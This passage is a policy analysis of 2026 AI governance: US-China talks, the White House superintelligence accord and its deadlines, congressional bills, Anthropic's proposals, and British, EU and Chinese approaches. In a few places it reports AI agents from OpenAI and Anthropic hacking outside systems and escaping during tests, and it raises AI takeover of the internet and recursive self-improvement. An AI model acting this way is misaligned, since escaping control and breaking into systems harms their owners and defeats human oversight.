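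Xi told Trump at the White House that, as the two biggest powers in AI, their countries were responsible for keeping it under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Even a government that wanted to develop AI as fast as possible could agree with that. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump, however, was reluctant to add guardrails at the time because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

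The announced results include no limit on training, no inspections of data centres and no change to American chip controls. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Whether they do will depend on the groups continuing to meet. Joe Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

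### What the November round produced

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later, so the promised exchange took place at least between the presidents. But there is no public sign that officials held a separate session of the dialogue, shared any testing methods or settled how the incident channel would work.

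The main result was an agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would require human involvement when a drone chooses its target, while the second would let the drone choose on its own as long as a person had started the operation.

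The Trump administration had wanted the freedom to use AI in fully autonomous weapons, as its February dispute with Anthropic showed. The narrower version would be much easier to reconcile with that position.

China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Beijing could easily disown a promise that only an American official has described, though China's silence doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

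On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The administration seems to think it can talk to China about accidents and weapons while racing it in everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1963, when they set up a hotline but kept building missiles.

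The talks are weak evidence that China might accept limits, which matters to the argument for racing. They show that Beijing will discuss AI risks with Washington despite US restrictions on its access to chips, which some critics of export controls had doubted. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the six companies promised

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models and run many of the data centres, did not.

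The accord is one page long and has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing": technical controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to check on the other three.

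At first there were no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
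| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without making any model safer. It has to hire the auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the work. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set them at the level it already meets. It also only has to aim to hold the board meeting.

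Still, the structure could make it harder for executives to ignore safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can ignore a safety team that reports only to them, but the structure could help if it let the team and the auditor go directly to independent board members, who can fire a chief executive. Whether the accord achieves this depends on details that each company will decide for itself.

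The worry about Amodei's embedded evaluators also applies to the auditors, because the companies will choose and presumably pay them. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to public accounting standards and can lose their licences. AI auditing has no comparable standards or licences yet.

#### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among seven companies that promised Biden to have outsiders help test their models before release, and Nvidia joined that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those promises. The companies averaged about half marks overall, but most scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

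Those scores may be too low, because a company can protect its models well without publishing how. But the scores differed widely between companies, and OpenAI scored more than 80%, so voluntary promises probably have some effect on companies that already want to keep them. Companies can also miss deadlines they set themselves. In February 2025, xAI said it would finish its safety framework within three months, but it took about six.

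Breaking a voluntary promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who could sue if it misled them about safety. But both routes would be slow, and vague promises are hard to enforce. For example, a company that had promised to hire an auditor would be in much more trouble for hiring none than for hiring a lenient one.

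Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views, since it mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't commit anyone to support them.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. He had argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so existing federal rules on AI still apply to the same companies.

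The White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term too. Xinhua's reports from both September and November nevertheless say "AI".

The new name could confuse the debate about superintelligence in the older sense. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord is about AI in general. Someone who sees only the accord's title might think the companies had agreed on how to control superintelligence. Confusion would be more serious in a statute. If Congress adopted Trump's term, a law against "superintelligence" would need to make clear that it did not outlaw ordinary AI.

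### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in Reason, objects that the ban would reach systems that already exist. A broad definition is a problem for the bill, but with a narrow one, officials might recognise superintelligence only after a company had built it.

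In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Other bills would provide for testing models or set conditions for releasing them, and one would loosen existing rules.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Likely effect on a lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and its precursors, pause advanced development | Would end the lead unless China stopped too |
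| Ban on recursive self-improvement, planned for 2027 | Casar | Stop AI from building better AI | Depends on how much faster such AI would make research |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Small if tests are quick |
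| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | House members of both parties | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards | Small |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Negotiators from both parties | Legal duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Depends on how often officials used the power |
| SANDBOX Act, September 2025 | Ted Cruz (Republican) | Let companies apply for waivers from federal rules for two years, renewable for up to ten in total | Meant to increase it |

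#### How each proposal answers the China objection

China is the biggest problem for the ban. An American law cannot stop DeepSeek, and a pause that lasted longer than the American lead would let Chinese companies move ahead. Even if supporters intended the ban as a first step towards a treaty, Washington would be giving up its strongest bargaining position, the ability to keep developing AI, before Beijing had agreed to anything. A law that took effect only once China accepted equivalent limits would avoid this problem, though it might never take effect.

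Supporters could also reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would be a disaster whoever built it, so no country would gain by building it first. That reply is consistent if the expected harm is large enough, but it is much less convincing to someone who thinks American companies would build superintelligence more safely than Chinese ones, or that China would build it at about the same time anyway.

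The narrower ban looks easier to defend, because people could still improve models themselves. How far it would set the United States back depends on how powerful recursive self-improvement is. If AI speeds up research only modestly, the United States could give up recursive self-improvement and still keep most of its lead. If AI could compress years of research into months, a rival that used it this way would quickly overtake a country that had banned the practice. Unfortunately, that is also the case in which losing control is most likely and the ban is most needed.

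Such a law would also be hard to write. AI already helps the companies' researchers with much of their work, so lawmakers would have to specify how much help is too much. Inspectors would struggle to judge how much of an idea came from a person.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill fits the polls better, since most Americans support safety testing even when a pollster mentions the race with China. Its sponsors can argue that tests would also reveal whether a foreign government could turn a model against the United States. In January 2025 Hawley also introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China almost entirely. The usual argument between speed and safety leaves out his position, which is to regulate American companies and restrict Chinese ones at the same time.

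Cruz accepts the argument for racing China and wants fewer rules. His SANDBOX Act would let companies seek waivers from regulations, but it would not end regulation, because officials could refuse them. The waivers would make little difference to companies as long as Congress passes few rules on AI.

The export-control measures in the annual defence bill address the China objection more directly than any of these. By slowing China down, they could give American companies time for tests or even a real slowdown. Congress could combine them with a safety law, though oddly the two have mostly moved separately.

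#### The votes

None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Democrats will then control both houses, but without enough votes to pass whatever they like. They held 47 Senate seats and gained at least seven. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 54 seats they would need at least six Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and two thirds of the House. A safety law therefore needs either the president's agreement or a serious Republican revolt, like the one that defeated the moratorium on state laws in 2025. Mandatory testing might get both, but a ban on superintelligence has little chance of getting either.

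### What Anthropic asks of Congress

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes that a federal law on frontier AI should cover five things:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement"
- pacing the frontier

The first three would mostly give officials and outside experts more information, much as California's SB 53 does. The last two would limit what companies could do with AI. They go well beyond the accord, and the limit on recursive self-improvement is close to Casar's ban. The difference is in the word "full". Amodei would let AI help build its successors as long as the process did not run too fast, while a ban would have to stop it at some defined point.

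He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still answers the China objection by proposing to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. He also praised the White House for the new incident channel.

Anthropic says it has begun to follow its own proposals. Besides the training delay and the trial waiting period for new models, it now has outside evaluators working inside the company. Amodei calls these measures "first steps" and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

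The proposals would be easier to assess if they included numbers. A speed limit needs a measure of speed, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Benchmark scores can jump without much change in what a model can do in practice. Limits on computing power would not capture gains from better training methods. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic works relied on internal data and interviews that a company might not give to a regulator it feared.

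The China condition is another weakness because if companies may speed up whenever a Chinese rival gets close, each will have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is. A regulator would need its own estimate, and estimates of the lead already range from almost nothing to more than a year. Supporters can reasonably reply that a law without the condition would be even less likely to pass.

Sacks had suggested in September that companies might want regulations that favoured them, and Anthropic has less to fear than its competitors from duties it has already taken on. A law could reduce this advantage by exempting small companies, as California and New York do with their revenue thresholds, but the advantage would remain among the largest companies. Almost any good safety rule favours some company, though, because one will usually have adopted the practice first. Anthropic's possible motive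 is therefore a reason to read the proposal closely, but not to reject it.

### Concession or a way to keep going?

Some evidence suggests that public concern pushed the White House and the companies into concessions. Sixteen days after dismissing the warnings about AI, Trump presented a safety accord. In between, most adults told AP-NORC they disapproved of how he handled AI. At the White House meeting, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The deadlines came a month after Republicans lost both houses of Congress. If the accord had been only an election gesture, the administration would have had little reason to return to it in December.

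On the other hand, the accord was a small concession. It does not slow down any company, and Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" AI. OpenAI spent that day presenting products that make its AI more independent. The government had also done more before the public argument over a slowdown than it did afterwards. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market, and a promise to hire auditors looks like a milder substitute.

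Both readings may overstate the influence of public opinion. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September, but the companies disclosed a series of break-ins over the summer. Those gave officials worried about national security a reason to act regardless of public opinion. Public concern probably helps explain why Trump wanted a signing ceremony. The argument for racing China probably also shaped the terms, since nothing the companies signed would delay them much.

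Campaigners for a slowdown were not satisfied. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. The administration's actions in 2027 should give better evidence of whether the concession was real. Backing mandatory audits in the new Congress, after the election, would show that it was. If officials instead cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, it will have served mainly to keep the industry from being slowed down.

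The new Democratic committee chairs could also demand the companies' records of how they negotiated the accord. Earlier drafts might show whether anyone proposed stronger commitments and who had them removed. The White House could resist handing over its own papers, but companies have much weaker grounds for refusing a subpoena.

Meeting the December and January deadlines will reveal little, because a company would meet them under either reading. A company's response would reveal more if an auditor found a serious fault in a model that was ready for sale. If the company delayed the release and published the finding while a competitor moved ahead, it would be accepting a disadvantage that the accord does not require.

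## How Britain, the European Union and China have handled the same tension

Many people outside the United States worry about AI too, and their governments also fear that strict rules would leave them behind. But British, European and Chinese officials mostly fear depending on other countries' technology, while American officials fear losing first place.

### What people in other countries think

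The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) and found almost as many people excited as nervous about AI. People were more excited in Asia and Latin America and more nervous in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and only 29% were excited.

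Ipsos surveys people online, which makes some of these comparisons doubtful. In Britain, the United States and most of western Europe, its samples resemble the adult population under 75. In countries such as India and Indonesia, where fewer people are online, its samples are more urban, educated and prosperous than the public. The surveys may therefore overstate excitement in Asia because they underrepresent poorer people. The average also counts every country equally, whatever its population. The question was about AI products, not the speed of AI development.

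Pew Research Center, which mostly uses random samples abroad, found less enthusiasm in the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025. In none of them were more than three in ten adults mainly excited about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, which puts all five among the most worried countries in the survey.

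Americans differ more from people elsewhere in how they see their own government. Most people in Pew's survey trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while Americans were about evenly divided. People in other countries also doubt the US government. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, reports that across the 25 countries a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

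Europeans want rules for AI but don't necessarily dislike it. In a European Commission survey published in February 2025, 62% of EU citizens viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation covered it.

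#### Polling in China

Chinese respondents have been far more positive about AI. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Pew's 2025 survey did not include China.

The Chinese figure needs more caution than the others. The online sample over-represented educated city dwellers, and foreign pollsters can work in China only through licensed firms, under official supervision. People may also avoid criticising something their government promotes. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in 2024 with questions about the Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents said they supported it when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% when the researchers used a method that hid each person's answer.

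AI is a less dangerous subject than the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. Even a drop of 30 points would leave Chinese respondents more positive than American ones. Decades of rising incomes also give many Chinese people a good reason to welcome new technology. The polls are therefore decent evidence that educated Chinese city dwellers like AI products, but poor evidence of what the public thinks about the government's handling of AI.

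### Britain

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. Donelan, then the technology secretary, said it committed them to understanding the emerging risks of frontier AI better. The declaration imposed no requirements on companies. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued against rushing into regulation, and leading companies agreed to "deepen access" to their models, according to Quartz. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to test the models.

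The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, but put growth first after winning. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on AI. Officials said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security, though critics suspected the government wanted to please Washington. Three days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The change narrowed the institute's work more than it weakened it, because the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities.

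#### Which race British ministers worry about

British ministers use the language of competition as readily as American ones. In a speech on AI, Kyle (2025), Donelan's Labour successor, said that Soviet engineers had fallen behind by copying American microchips and that Britain must "think like the US, not act like the USSR".

The next technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was more worried about American companies than about China. Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future* reports her warning in April 2026 that Britain could end up at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere. Five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. Kendall repeated the figure in June to argue for "greater sovereign control", by which she meant backing British companies and chipmakers.

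Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models before reversing the decision in October. Britain had no AI law that could have provoked the block, so staying unregulated had not guaranteed access.

#### Burnham's compact and the missing bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon spoke about AI in much stronger terms. In September he said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about it (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

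On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the agreement he wants, a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
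- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

That afternoon the AI Security Institute warned in a published letter to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute added that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

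Burnham hopes to get the compact signed at the G20 summit in November 2027, under Britain's presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. Amodei's September forecast implies that AI agents might be able to take over the internet before the summit. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump said in November that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Trump might accept the first three guardrails as voluntary promises, since they resemble the White House accord, but he seems much less likely to accept binding ones.

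Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, and has given no timetable for the bill. A parliamentary committee on human rights called for comprehensive legislation in September. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

Other ministers have given different reasons for waiting. At the Labour Party's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to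 be committing a crime. A bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that companies can train their models in Texas and sell them in Britain, so rules that only keep training out of the country do little to protect people there.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a better case on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that Britain relies on the best American systems and should not make them harder to get, and he rejected compulsory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

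That fear is reasonable for a country of about 70 million people, since a company might rather launch late there than change a product it sells everywhere. But Reynolds's position removes most of Burnham's third guardrail, because independent experts who need a company's permission can check only what it chooses to show them.

In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers could hold this power without ever using it, so the proposal is compatible with what Reynolds said. The power could still change how companies behave if they thought an inspection was likely.

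### The European Union

The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law of the three. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It puts heavier duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, for example software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

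Developers of general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document how they built a model, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's and New York's laws set the threshold ten times higher, and DeepSeek's V3 would fall below all three thresholds.

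#### The competitiveness argument

European officials began to doubt parts of the law almost as soon as it came into force. In a September 2024 report to the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's slow growth partly on its weakness in technology and its burdensome rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that leadership in AI was "still up for grabs". That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

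The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

Competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the bodies writing the technical standards companies need in order to comply were running late. But the delay leaves people with less protection where AI is most likely to affect them personally. Rejected job applicants, for example, have to wait more than a year longer for rules meant to make hiring software fairer.

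The postponement did not cover the most powerful models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European lawmakers relaxed the timetable for ordinary uses of AI but kept control over frontier models. Most of those models come from American companies, so this choice burdens Europe's own industry relatively little. It also fits the safety argument, since the most capable models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

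#### A first test of the powers

The Commission's first big case concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October it asked both companies for information about the incidents, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

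The Commission may find that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers raised this objection as early as October. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, a company could face strict duties when it sells a model in Europe but almost none while testing a more dangerous, unreleased one. The rules would then apply too late in a model's development to cover accidents like those of summer 2026.

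### China

The Chinese government regulates AI products before they reach the public, an approach that American officials often describe as a way to lose the race. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check the chatbot's answers for a list of risks that begins with political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

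These rules are binding, and hundreds of services have gone through the approval process. But their main purpose is to control what people read. They exempt research and systems not offered to the Chinese public, so DeepSeek can train a model without this approval. A chatbot could also answer every political question acceptably and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. China's experience shows that developers can make fast progress while waiting for approval of their products. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they had to prove that a model was safe before training it or using it internally.

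Concern for the industry has softened the Chinese rules too. A draft from April 2023 would have required everything a chatbot generated to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. The final version, issued three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The government also planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from its legislative agenda in 2025.

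#### Do Chinese leaders describe a race?

China's leaders usually cite competition as a reason for self-reliance. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that AI was important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told it that China must become self-reliant in AI chips and basic software. He also called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for early-warning systems. American export controls give him a much stronger reason to fear dependence than Kendall has.

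The Chinese government's main plan, the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025, is about using AI. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to health care. This supports the view Kyle Chan put to Congress that Beijing is not chiefly trying to build superintelligence first, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a government with secret plans for superintelligence would probably publish the same targets.

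Chinese officials speak against racing when they address foreign audiences. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries in AI. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with its headquarters in Shanghai, and said AI should not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation would give China more influence over global rules and perhaps easier access to technology that Washington withholds. American negotiators could still test the proposal by asking Beijing to accept inspections in China as part of it.

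### What is peculiar to the United States

| | Public opinion | Main competitive fear | Binding rules on frontier AI | What officials softened or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 62% nervous about AI products | Dependence on American companies | None specific to frontier models | A bill promised in 2024 |
| European Union | Most want careful management of AI at work | Falling behind in technology and growth | Yes, with fines up to 3% of turnover | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months |
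| China | Very positive in online polls | Dependence on American chips | Yes for public services, mainly on content | A general AI law |
| United States | 64% say too fast | China taking the lead | State laws, but no general federal law | Federal rules, while trying to block state ones |

Competition weakened or delayed rules under all four governments, so the tension between caution and speed is not uniquely American. Public worry also doesn't predict which governments will regulate. Britain, for example, still has no AI law, although its public is more nervous about AI than most.

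The United States differs most clearly in its power to slow frontier AI development directly, because most of the leading companies are American. A British law would mostly apply to companies whose staff, computers and owners are abroad. The United States has more to lose from caution because it has a lead, but its caution would also achieve more. American officials therefore have a weaker claim than British ministers to the excuse that the important decisions are out of their hands.

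American officials have also cited competition to argue against both federal and state rules. In 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress tried to block state AI laws without offering a federal replacement. EU law also overrides conflicting national laws, but the EU wrote detailed rules of its own first. Winning public support for the American approach is harder because Americans already have unusually little faith in their government's ability to regulate AI.

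American restraint could make rules much easier to pass in allied countries that now hold back for fear of losing American technology. Reynolds, for example, would have less reason to fear losing access to new models if the United States required the same tests as Britain, since companies would have to pass them anyway. Supporters of racing often say that American restraint would achieve nothing because China would ignore it, but it could have this effect on allies even if they are right about China.
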